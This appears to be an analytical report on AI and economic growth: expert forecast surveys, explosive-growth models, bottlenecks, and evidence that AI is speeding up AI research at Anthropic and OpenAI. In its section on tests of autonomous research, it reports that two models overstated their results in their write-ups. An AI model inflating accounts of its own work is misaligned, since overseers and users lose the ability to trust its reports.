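Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 (3%) completed the survey, and 26 were later excluded because they did not meet the criteria. The team had hoped to recruit 50 well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, but got two. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less cited than those invited. Adjusting for experience and continent changed the results little. However, people willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI may think about it differently from their colleagues, and no adjustment can correct for that.

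The medians also do not show how widely opinions vary. About a quarter of the AI experts gave a best guess of at least 10% growth for the late 2040s in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts, to keep a few extreme answers from dominating the variance. The cap does not affect the medians in the table, but it treats a 30% forecast as 10%, so it probably understates how much experts disagree about a world with very capable AI. The calculation also leaves out about 16% of the economists' forecasts for the late 2040s, because their ranges and probabilities were inconsistent with each other.

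The forecasts for 2025–2029 give little information about the effects of rapid progress, because the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, a year after that period ends. Most of the growth would therefore come before that AI exists. The forecasts for the late 2040s are more informative, but they may still be too close to past growth rates. The survey displayed historical data next to the questions, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge could have influenced the answers.

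### Forecasts made later in 2026

In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group that answers monthly surveys, received a shorter version of the same questions. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey. Growth forecasts for the late 2040s were half a percentage point higher, at 3.0% overall and 4.0% in the rapid scenario. The panel's economists specialize in AI, so the difference may reflect who answered rather than a change in opinion.

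The panel forecast growth again between June 16 and July 7. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and saw a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. In February, the panel's median for the United States was also 5%. The two questions cover different countries, but there is no sign that the advances of early 2026 changed experts' minds about how rapid progress would affect growth.

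Most other polls ask whether AI's effect will be large but don't specify a size. The Clark Center's earlier pair of polls, *AI and Growth*, asked American and European economists whether AI would substantially raise the growth of income per person over ten years. Weighted by confidence, 46% of the Americans agreed and 47% were uncertain, and the Europeans answered almost identically. In October 2026, the *Financial Times* published a poll of 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, reports that 54% expected many or nearly all G20 economies to get significant growth and productivity gains from AI within ten years.

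These answers are compatible with the survey by Karger and colleagues, because an economist could well call an extra half a percentage point a year significant. They do not show that economists now expect a transformation.

Economists in recent surveys are optimistic about productivity but worried about finance. The *Economic Policy Survey* (2026), from the National Association for Business Economics, found both attitudes among 151 members in September. Macroeconomists in a December survey, described in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), expected continued growth but thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause of the next recession.

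A few people have made bolder predictions. According to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), Gad Levanon expects the US economy to grow by 3% to 4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected such growth only in the rapid scenario, though their forecasts allowed for recessions. The same article describes a bet on whether US GDP per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, so betting on the rise would break even on average if its probability were 20%.

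### The scenarios compared with AI in December 2026

AI has already passed parts of the slow scenario, four years early. Assuming a 27-hour time horizon and a typical slope, METR's curve implies that the best models succeed on about 74% of software tasks that take a person eight hours, while the slow scenario requires about half. They succeed on about 42% of five-day (40-hour) tasks, well short of the "almost all" in the moderate scenario. METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work, and the best agent produced acceptable work on only 15.8% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects.

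In mathematics, the slow scenario is out of date. It describes AI that rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but in 2026 models settled several conjectures that had been open for decades. On business tasks, AI is between the slow and moderate scenarios. The best model completed about 70% of ORGWorld's simulated nine-hour workdays, which are far longer than the slow scenario's one-hour tasks, but a company could not rely on it to run a project for several days. These results are not evidence about household robots, which a panel in 2030 would also have to consider.

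The 38.6% probability that economists gave to slow AI progress now looks too high, and the 14% they gave to rapid progress may be too low. Changing the probabilities to 10% for slow, 50% for moderate and 40% for rapid progress would raise their weighted average growth forecast for the late 2040s only from about 2.6% to 3.0%. For a much higher forecast, economists would have to expect more growth from capable AI.

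The speed of AI adoption is an early test of the economists' view. They expected generative AI to assist 10.1% of American work hours at the beginning of 2030, or 24.2% in the rapid scenario. The share was 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. If it keeps rising at its pace since 2024, it will be about 11% at the beginning of 2030. To reach 24.2%, it would have to rise about four times as fast.

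## Whether automation could make growth itself speed up

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines growth as explosive if world output rises at least 30% above its highest level in any earlier year, so a recovery from a disaster does not count.

An economy could meet this definition in two ways. It might grow explosively for a decade while AI takes over most jobs, then slow down because little is left to automate. Or growth might keep getting faster because each year's growth helps cause more growth the next year. A limit on total output rules out endless acceleration but still allows a ten-year burst.

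### Labor that can be manufactured

A country can get more machines by investing, but it cannot get more workers that way. In the textbook production function with a capital share of one third, doubling the machines raises output by only 26% if the number of workers stays the same. Each further doubling costs twice as much as the last and adds another 26%. Investment alone therefore cannot keep a rich economy growing for long.

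AI that could do any job would remove this limit, because companies could build more of it like any other machine. Trammell and Korinek start from the simplest case, in which machines can replace workers completely:

Y = aK + bL

Here K is the value of the machines, L is the number of workers, and a and b are what a unit of each produces in a year. Suppose a is 0.5, so machines costing 20 produce 10 a year. An economy with an output of 100 that reinvests 20% of it buys machines costing 20, and output rises to 110. The next year it reinvests 22, and output rises to 121. Ignoring wear and tear, output grows by 10% a year indefinitely, without new technology or more people. The growth rate is a times the share of output reinvested.

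Growth in this example is fast but steady, and it accelerates if the machines also improve. If a rises by 5% a year, reinvestment alone brings growth above 30% after about 23 years. Human workers would earn a shrinking share of total income, although Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall.

How fast such an economy could grow depends on the price of an artificial worker. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that even without technical progress, growth exceeds 30% a year if

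cost of an artificial worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output reinvested. At 20%, which is normal for a Western country, the worker must cost no more than about $15,000. They put the actual cost at almost exactly that, using 2023 chip prices and a rough estimate that the brain performs 10^15 calculations a second. But a less favorable estimate of the brain is ten times higher, and an economy with artificial workers at $150,000 each would have to reinvest everything it produced. Computing prices were halving about every two and a half years, so it would take them roughly eight years to make up a tenfold difference.

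### More researchers and more ideas

Artificial workers could also do research. A better machine design or drug benefits everyone who uses it, so one discovery can raise output across the economy. However, new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling research effort eventually raises American productivity by only about 25%.

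Even this modest return would make growth accelerate if AI did all the work. Doubling the machines and AI workers would double output directly, and the extra research would raise it by another 25%, to 2.5 times its old level. The economy could then reinvest 2.5 times as much, so the next doubling would come sooner. Growth would still accelerate if doubling the machines and AI workers directly raised output by less than 100%, for example because land was scarce. The threshold is about 60%, at which the 25% gain from research would bring output to just double its old level.

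A similar loop may have sped up growth for most of history. More output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output further, so the population grew faster and faster. The loop broke around 1900, when people in richer countries began having fewer children. AI would restore it by letting us turn output into workers again.

Automating research alone would do much less. In Trammell and Korinek's version of the standard model, automating research but not production raises the growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. With a population growing by 1% a year, technology would improve by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%. It could improve faster during the transition, however. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human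 researchers in the world.

### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

The argument so far assumes that AI can do everything. If it can do only part of the work, the Baumol effect (or Baumol's cost disease) slows growth by shifting spending toward whatever has not improved. As machines get better at their part, that part matters less for further growth.

The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one thing with another when prices change. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% fall in the relative price of a group of tasks raises its use relative to other tasks by only about 5%. If two groups of tasks each make up half of the economy, output is then

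Y = 1 / (0.5/X₁ + 0.5/X₂)

where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts done of each, both starting at 1. If AI does the first group ten times as much, output rises to 1.82. If it does that group without limit and for free, the first term disappears and output rises to 2. An infinite improvement in half of the economy only doubles output.

This calculation assumes that the workers who used to do the automated tasks are idle. If they all move to the remaining tasks, the number of people doing those tasks doubles, X₂ rises to 2 and output quadruples to 4. Output then stops growing unless productivity in the remaining tasks also rises.

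Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a growth model on this logic in 2019. In Trammell and Korinek's restatement, the economy grows at a steady rate if AI and other machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. With an elasticity of 0.5 and plenty of machines, automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year produces growth of about 2% a year. Two centuries of automation are therefore compatible with the unremarkable growth rates of rich countries.

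Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they calculate that doing all the work of today's software for free and without limit would raise GDP by about 2%, because software makes up about 2% of the economy. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by 50%. Both results assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. At the elasticity of 0.3 that they prefer, the gain from cognitive work falls to about 18%.

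The 18% is probably too low, because the calculation again leaves the replaced workers idle. Cognitive workers would be half the workforce in this example. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48%, even at an elasticity of 0.3. But retraining half a country's workers would take many years, and some, such as accountants retrained as electricians, may never do their new jobs well.

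No one has a good measurement of the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor in the United States run from about 0.4 to 0.87, but companies can respond to expensive labor by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labor look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also estimated how much automation has contributed to past growth. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in several industries and judge how far companies had automated each one over the decades. They estimate that if American companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their existing machines, they would have lost at least 87% of their TFP growth up to 2023. Machines have improved so much faster than people that growth comes mainly from automating more tasks.

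They call this use of ChatGPT "heroic", and the results depend on it. In their main estimate, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap drops to 0.1 points.

Jones and Tonetti then simulated two futures, in which automation speeds up both production and research. The figures are from their March 2026 draft.

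| | Machines improve as they have in American business since 1950 | All machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Yearly growth | 2.5% by 2075 | about 6% in 2030 and almost 10% in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks |

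Infinite income is impossible, so the second future really describes growth that accelerates until something outside the model stops it. The simulation also starts too fast, with growth of 4.2% a year in 2020, about twice the usual American rate. It could still describe a later period, after AI has spread.

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. For example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones also expects AI to be perhaps the most transformative technology of the modern era. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) stresses that he expects slow growth even with very rapid progress in AI. Making an AI model much better at tasks it already does well doesn't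 speed up the other tasks.

### Physical work

If AI could do only office work, manual jobs would remain a large bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably still do some work for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. In May 2026, AI Frontiers observed that robots still struggled to fold laundry and wash dishes, although AI could pass medical licensing exams. Homes are especially hard for robots because every room is different. Robots should spread first in factories, where companies can arrange parts and machines to suit them.

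Needing a robot body would also raise the cost of an artificial worker. Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 figure covers only computing, while an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding cost about $100,000. If every artificial worker needed such a body, then by their formula the economy would have to reinvest about 83% of its output to grow by 30% a year, which no country could do for long. Many artificial workers would need no body, and mass production would make robots cheaper. Still, explosive growth depends at least as much on the price of robots as on the price of AI.

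Erdil and Besiroglu consider slow progress in physical work one of the more convincing reasons to doubt explosive growth. They reply that the delay would have to be very long to prevent it. If automation made the world 10,000 times richer but took 80 years, growth would average about 12% a year. They think the slowest plausible transition is 30 to 40 years, which would mean average growth of 26% to 36%. But these rates assume an extremely large gain. A hundredfold gain over 40 years would require only 12% a year.

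### Energy, land and construction

The Earth has room for a much larger economy. Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Erdil and Besiroglu add that cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5% of the habitable land. They conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold before energy or land stopped it, even if the economy never used either more efficiently than it does today.

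At 30% a year, however, an economy grows a hundredfold in less than 18 years. These limits therefore allow a short period of explosive growth, but not a century of it unless people learn to get far more value from the same resources.

Scarce resources could slow growth long before they run out. Owners of land and other natural resources receive less than 5% of income today. Trammell and Korinek assume that this share stays at 5% after machines have replaced all labor. Long-run growth is then the growth rate of TFP divided by 0.05. If TFP grew at 1.2% a year, as it has in American business since 1950, output would grow by 24% a year, or by 12% if the resource share were 10%. Both rates are many times today's but below the 30% that defines explosive growth. If machines were a poor substitute for land and energy, the resource share would rise over time and growth would slow further.

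Construction time could limit growth sooner. Power stations, mines and chip factories take years to complete, and each depends on equipment from the others. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, China's economy grew around 10% a year for long periods and about 15% at its fastest. They argue that explosive growth requires only twice China's best rate, and that AI would help with the construction. But China could copy technology and buy equipment from richer countries, which the world as a whole cannot do.

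### Regulation and the wish for human service

Laws can preserve a bottleneck after the technology to remove it exists. If courts and hospitals must have a person supervise every decision, the supervisors limit how much work AI can do there. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because any country that held back would give up enormous wealth and military power. They cite the example of England, which tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and companies from exporting machinery. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

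England, however, was trying to stop other countries from using the technology. Domestic rules that protect patients or jobs often have strong support and can last for decades. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that a large, visible AI failure could frighten governments into adopting stricter rules. Regulation seems more likely to spread the gains over a longer period than to prevent them, but that may be enough to keep growth below 30%.

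People may also want a human to do certain work even when AI does it better. Chess programs have beaten the best players for decades, but audiences still watch human tournaments. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sports and religious services as other possible examples. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that such work makes up 5% to 10% of today's tasks. Even if the share were 25% and the elasticity were only one third, they calculate that output could still rise about eightfold. That would be explosive if it happened within eight years, but over 30 years it would mean growth of about 7% a year.

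The estimate may be too low for a much richer society. People who can buy every manufactured product for almost nothing might spend most of their income on human attention, including kinds that don't exist yet.

A related objection is that artificial workers don't buy anything, so all the extra output would have to go to the existing population. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply GDP many times, without new technology. But some of what those residents buy is other people's time, and robots would replace only some of that.

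### Ideas that are harder to find

Explosive growth is less likely if research has bottlenecks of its own. In Benjamin Jones's (2025) model, AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of research tasks AI does, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back progress. If AI proposes a thousand drugs a day but clinical trials take as long as before, patients will get new drugs hardly any sooner. Trammell and Korinek add that research may need information from ordinary economic activity, such as how a new machine performs in a real factory, and even a vast number of virtual researchers would then have to wait for it.

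Faster research could also weaken the incentive to invest in it. A company pays for research because it expects to profit until a competitor finds something better. If AI cut that period from ten years to six months, many projects would no longer be profitable. In some growth models, this effect keeps growth from accelerating, however many researchers AI supplies. Governments could fund more of the research, but the simplest argument for explosive growth still has a serious gap because it leaves out private incentives.

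However, returns to research vary widely between fields. According to Trammell and Korinek, the efficiency of computer chips has grown about five times as fast as the number of people working to improve them. The average return across the economy may therefore understate what automated research could achieve in the fields that matter most to AI.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field speeds up research in others and higher output pays for more research everywhere. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors makes growth explode within six years. The model includes bottlenecks, but they do not prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough. This is a possible result under favorable assumptions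 rather than a forecast, because the simulation starts from fully automated software research, which does not exist yet.

### When the last tasks go

Bottlenecks matter less as automation nears completion. The table extends the earlier example, with an elasticity of 0.5 and AI doing all the automated tasks for free.

| Share of today's tasks that people still do | Output if replaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
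|---|---|---|
| 50% | × 2 | × 4 |
| 25% | × 4 | × 16 |
| 10% | × 10 | × 100 |
| 5% | × 20 | × 400 |

In the last column, automating the first 5% of tasks raises output by 11%, while cutting the share left to humans from 10% to 5% quadruples it. An economy could therefore automate most of its work with little visible acceleration, then grow very fast as it automates the last tasks. If the final 5% is never automated, output cannot exceed 400 times today's level.

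These multiples are too high for any actual economy, because no one can do the automated tasks for free or without limit. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million human-level AI workers, a small addition to a global workforce of billions. The multiples are also very sensitive to the elasticity, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 changes the last row to × 3.6 and × 72.

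In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement about growth to how seriously each side takes weak links, but the speed of automation matters as much. In Jones and Tonetti's model, with its elasticity of 0.3, growth of 30% a year requires machines to take over about 17% of the remaining human tasks every year, if nothing else improves. They put the starting rate of automation at 1.7% a year in their ordinary-business scenario and 4% in their computer-industry scenario. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, Bayesian Investor (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because automation will come earlier than Jones imagines, a view that is compatible with most of the weak-link theory.

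National statistics show no sign of such a change so far. Trammell and Korinek report that capital still complements labor rather than replacing it, and that computing equipment's share of investment is not rising sharply. Both findings held when they updated the data to 2025. This is evidence against a growth explosion already being under way, but weaker evidence against a later one, since growth would accelerate mostly near the end of the process.

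Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do most or all work, and that any probability below 20% would be unreasonably low. They warn against treating the objections to explosive growth as independent. If AI is very good at solving problems, it will probably help with robots, energy and scientific research together, and if it is worse than expected, all three will remain obstacles. Their even odds seem high for growth of 30% a year, which needs cheap robots, rapid construction and permissive laws at roughly the same time. Growth of 5% or 10% would need much less to go right, but would still be a large acceleration for a rich economy.

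## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Forecasts that extend past trends assume that AI will keep improving at roughly its old pace. If AI takes over part of the research that improves it, the pace may rise and the forecasts will be too slow. Suppose a certain ability is six years away at the old pace. At twice that pace it is three years away. If the pace is twice the old one in the first year and four times in the second, it is only two years away. (METR's latest doubling times for the time horizon already include any acceleration in 2026, so it would be a mistake to halve them again.)

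People often confuse three claims about AI speeding up its own development. The first is that AI writes much of an AI company's code. The second is that AI makes the company's models improve faster overall. The third and most ambitious is that progress will keep accelerating even if the company gets no more computing power, because each model speeds up work on the next. Forethought, a research organization, calls this possibility a software intelligence explosion, and it might not happen even if AI wrote nearly all of a company's code.

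### More code and more research

Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its programs, and that a typical engineer there adds about eight times as much code as in the years before 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

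Coding is also only part of AI research. Epoch AI lists more than sixty research tasks in six categories, and current models automate some much better than others. People still have to decide which experiments to run and whether the results are meaningful.

Kwa (2026), who led METR's original time-horizon study, nevertheless thinks the eightfold figure implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done. For example, if coding and all other research work matter equally and can partly replace each other, eight times as much code raises research output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. This assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If half of it is padding, research output only doubles. Some of Kwa's METR colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

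A better measure of AI's help is how many times faster employees would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, to get as much done without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this serial labor acceleration and considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's staff had reached a factor of four with the Mythos model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that by October 2026, staff were saying in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

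Such polls deserve little trust. In METR's first trial with developers, AI made people slower while they thought it made them faster. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier staff survey at Anthropic and found too few respondents and badly framed questions. Even a researcher who is 12 times faster at desk work may still have to wait a week for a training run.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training measurements and figures on computing power, but did not ask to use the unreleased models. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted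 free use of Anthropic's models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The published part of the evidence is mainly a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic calculates for its own models. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that this amounts to the company making as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

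The interval covers only errors in the scores. The index also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark questions is distributed, and other reasonable assumptions give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa notes that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. As Lewis argued, the apparent pace depends on the scale. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4.

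METR confidently rules out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, as the cause of the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. By that estimate, AI contributes 0.8 times the old pace if the current pace is 2 times the old one, and 0.32 times the old pace if it is 1.4 times.

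Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. METR controlled its own conclusions and could disclose where the redactions mattered, so the estimate of a doubling is still an outside judgment. But the estimate depends on how METR interpreted data that it says had several plausible interpretations.

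Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that a private version of the report had a central estimate just below 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The result surprised some specialists. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

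### A late jump from reinforcement learning

Anthropic may instead have made the same jump that OpenAI made in 2024, but a year later. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, points out that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Developers train these models with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited that acceleration to coding agents, which were still too weak to help much. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025.

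This explanation fits the public data well. It would also explain why the speed-up is smaller when the index includes all developers, since the industry's leading models had already accelerated in 2024. METR believes AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration largely because of redacted evidence, so outsiders can't tell how strongly that evidence counts against a late jump.

A single unusually good model could also distort the trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a one-time jump at the arrival of Mythos. The best-fitting line after the jump was still 1.63 times as steep as the line before it. METR's data on unreleased models also made a lasting change look more plausible than a jump alone.

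If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, Anthropic's pace in 2027 should stay near its new level or fall as the easy gains run out. If AI labor caused it, the pace should rise further as the models improve, unless something else holds research back.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. One common form is log-perplexity, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A loss of 0.99 means that p was typically about 37% (e^−0.99), and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. Unlike many benchmarks, loss has not saturated.

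OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of some of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing the company's major results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to the range Pachocki names would take about five or six months at the new rate, compared with about three years at the old one.

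The faster fall in loss is striking because the usual scaling laws predict a slowdown, with each further cut in loss taking a larger increase in computing power than the last. But AI did not necessarily cause the change, and OpenAI may instead have been catching up. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around the break in the trend as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have trained larger models in quick succession with computing power it had been unable to use well.

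The published numbers make this quite plausible. The old trend implies a total fall of about 0.07 over more than three years, yet GPT-4 alone was 0.08 better than GPT-3.5. OpenAI's pretraining therefore seems to have improved very little between GPT-4 and early 2026, so part of the sevenfold change reflects how slow the earlier period was. Pachocki also says the AI-driven burst of pretraining advances is still to come, and could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027.

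Loss also doesn't capture much of what makes models useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that among reasoning models anyone can download, ability at a given loss still rises about half as fast as the best models improve overall.

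So a sevenfold acceleration in loss need not mean the same acceleration in ability, and two broad capability indexes show no matching change in trend. METR researchers suggest, only as a hypothesis, that this gap may arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

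### Tests that leave the research to AI

AI gets much weaker results when researchers hand it a whole project. Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even though they already knew about it.

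In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions from two papers that were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two projects are a very small sample, and researchers may judge rival answers to their own questions harshly. Still, the failures resemble those Epoch AI found when it tested models on its own everyday work, where the models also did worst at tasks that required judgment.

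These tests are good evidence that AI could not yet replace AI researchers in 2026. They are weaker evidence against a doubling of the pace, because AI can save researchers a lot of time without producing good ideas. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Anthropic's models have the same limits, and METR found that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though its staff described early signs that this could change soon.

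### The feedback loop in three stages

Faster AI progress does not necessarily keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages and asks how much we can learn from the assessment about each. He also co-wrote the simulation in which fully automated software research leads to explosive economic growth.

| Stage of the loop | Evidence from Anthropic | Davidson's conclusion |
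|---|---|---|
| Better AI supplies more research labor | A moderate rise in ability brought a large rise in labor | Much stronger than expected |
| More labor means more total research effort | The pace roughly doubled although growth in computing power did not speed up | Stronger than expected, but computing power may still become a limit |
| More research effort produces better AI | Reinforcement learning made progress easier for a given effort | A little stronger than expected |

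All three stages have to be strong for progress to accelerate without more computing power. Suppose one step of progress triples research labor, but total effort rises only 1.7-fold because experiments have to wait for computers. If the next step requires 1.5 times as much work, it takes 88% as long as the last one, and progress accelerates. If it requires twice as much work because ideas are getting harder to find, it takes 118% as long, and progress slows despite the extra labor.

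Davidson argues that anyone who doubts that AI labor caused the recent speed-up should give more credit to the last stage. If Anthropic's progress doubled with little help from AI, each unit of research effort must have produced more progress than before. This is true of the past year, but reinforcement learning may have been an unusually productive idea, and a loop needs a steady supply of such ideas.

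Davidson regards the assessment as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, which "could go either way". Even without further acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

### Experiments need computers

The main argument against a runaway loop is that researchers usually have to train models to find out whether an idea works. A million virtual researchers could propose many more experiments, but with the same number of chips they could not run many more. Some methods also show a benefit only in very large training runs, so small experiments might miss them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research but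 credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in ability.

How much this limits progress depends on how well labor can substitute for experiments. The table shows total research effort when labor speeds up and computing power stays the same, assuming the two start out equally important. The middle column uses an elasticity of substitution of 1, which makes effort the square root of the product of labor and computing power. The last column uses an elasticity of 0.5, as in the earlier examples about the whole economy.

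| Labor speed-up | Research effort, elasticity of 1 | Research effort, elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| × 2 | × 1.4 | × 1.3 |
| × 10 | × 3.2 | × 1.8 |
| × 100 | × 10 | × 2 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | × 2 |

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses the square-root rule to work out how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled the company's progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

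In this calculation, some progress comes from larger training runs and the rest from better methods. If each used to add one unit a year, the total was two. For the total to reach four while larger runs still add one, better methods must add three, so they must improve three times as fast. If larger runs mattered less, the factor could be 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about how much of the speed-up AI caused. Squaring this range gives a labor speed-up of 4 to 9. Cotra raises it to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

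Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report. The agreement is weak support, since the staff's figure comes from informal polls and Cotra's depends heavily on the square-root rule. But the same reasoning counts against the strictest view of the computing limit. With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort can at most double however much labor AI supplies, so methods could not improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Davidson likewise thinks a doubling rules out the strong bottlenecks that some economists have proposed.

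The strict view remains tenable if Anthropic's true speed-up is smaller. At 1.4 times the old pace, methods would have to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as before, and a labor speed-up of 4 to 9 times would be enough to achieve that even with an elasticity of 0.5. METR's range for Anthropic's pace is therefore wide enough to support opposite conclusions about the computing limit.

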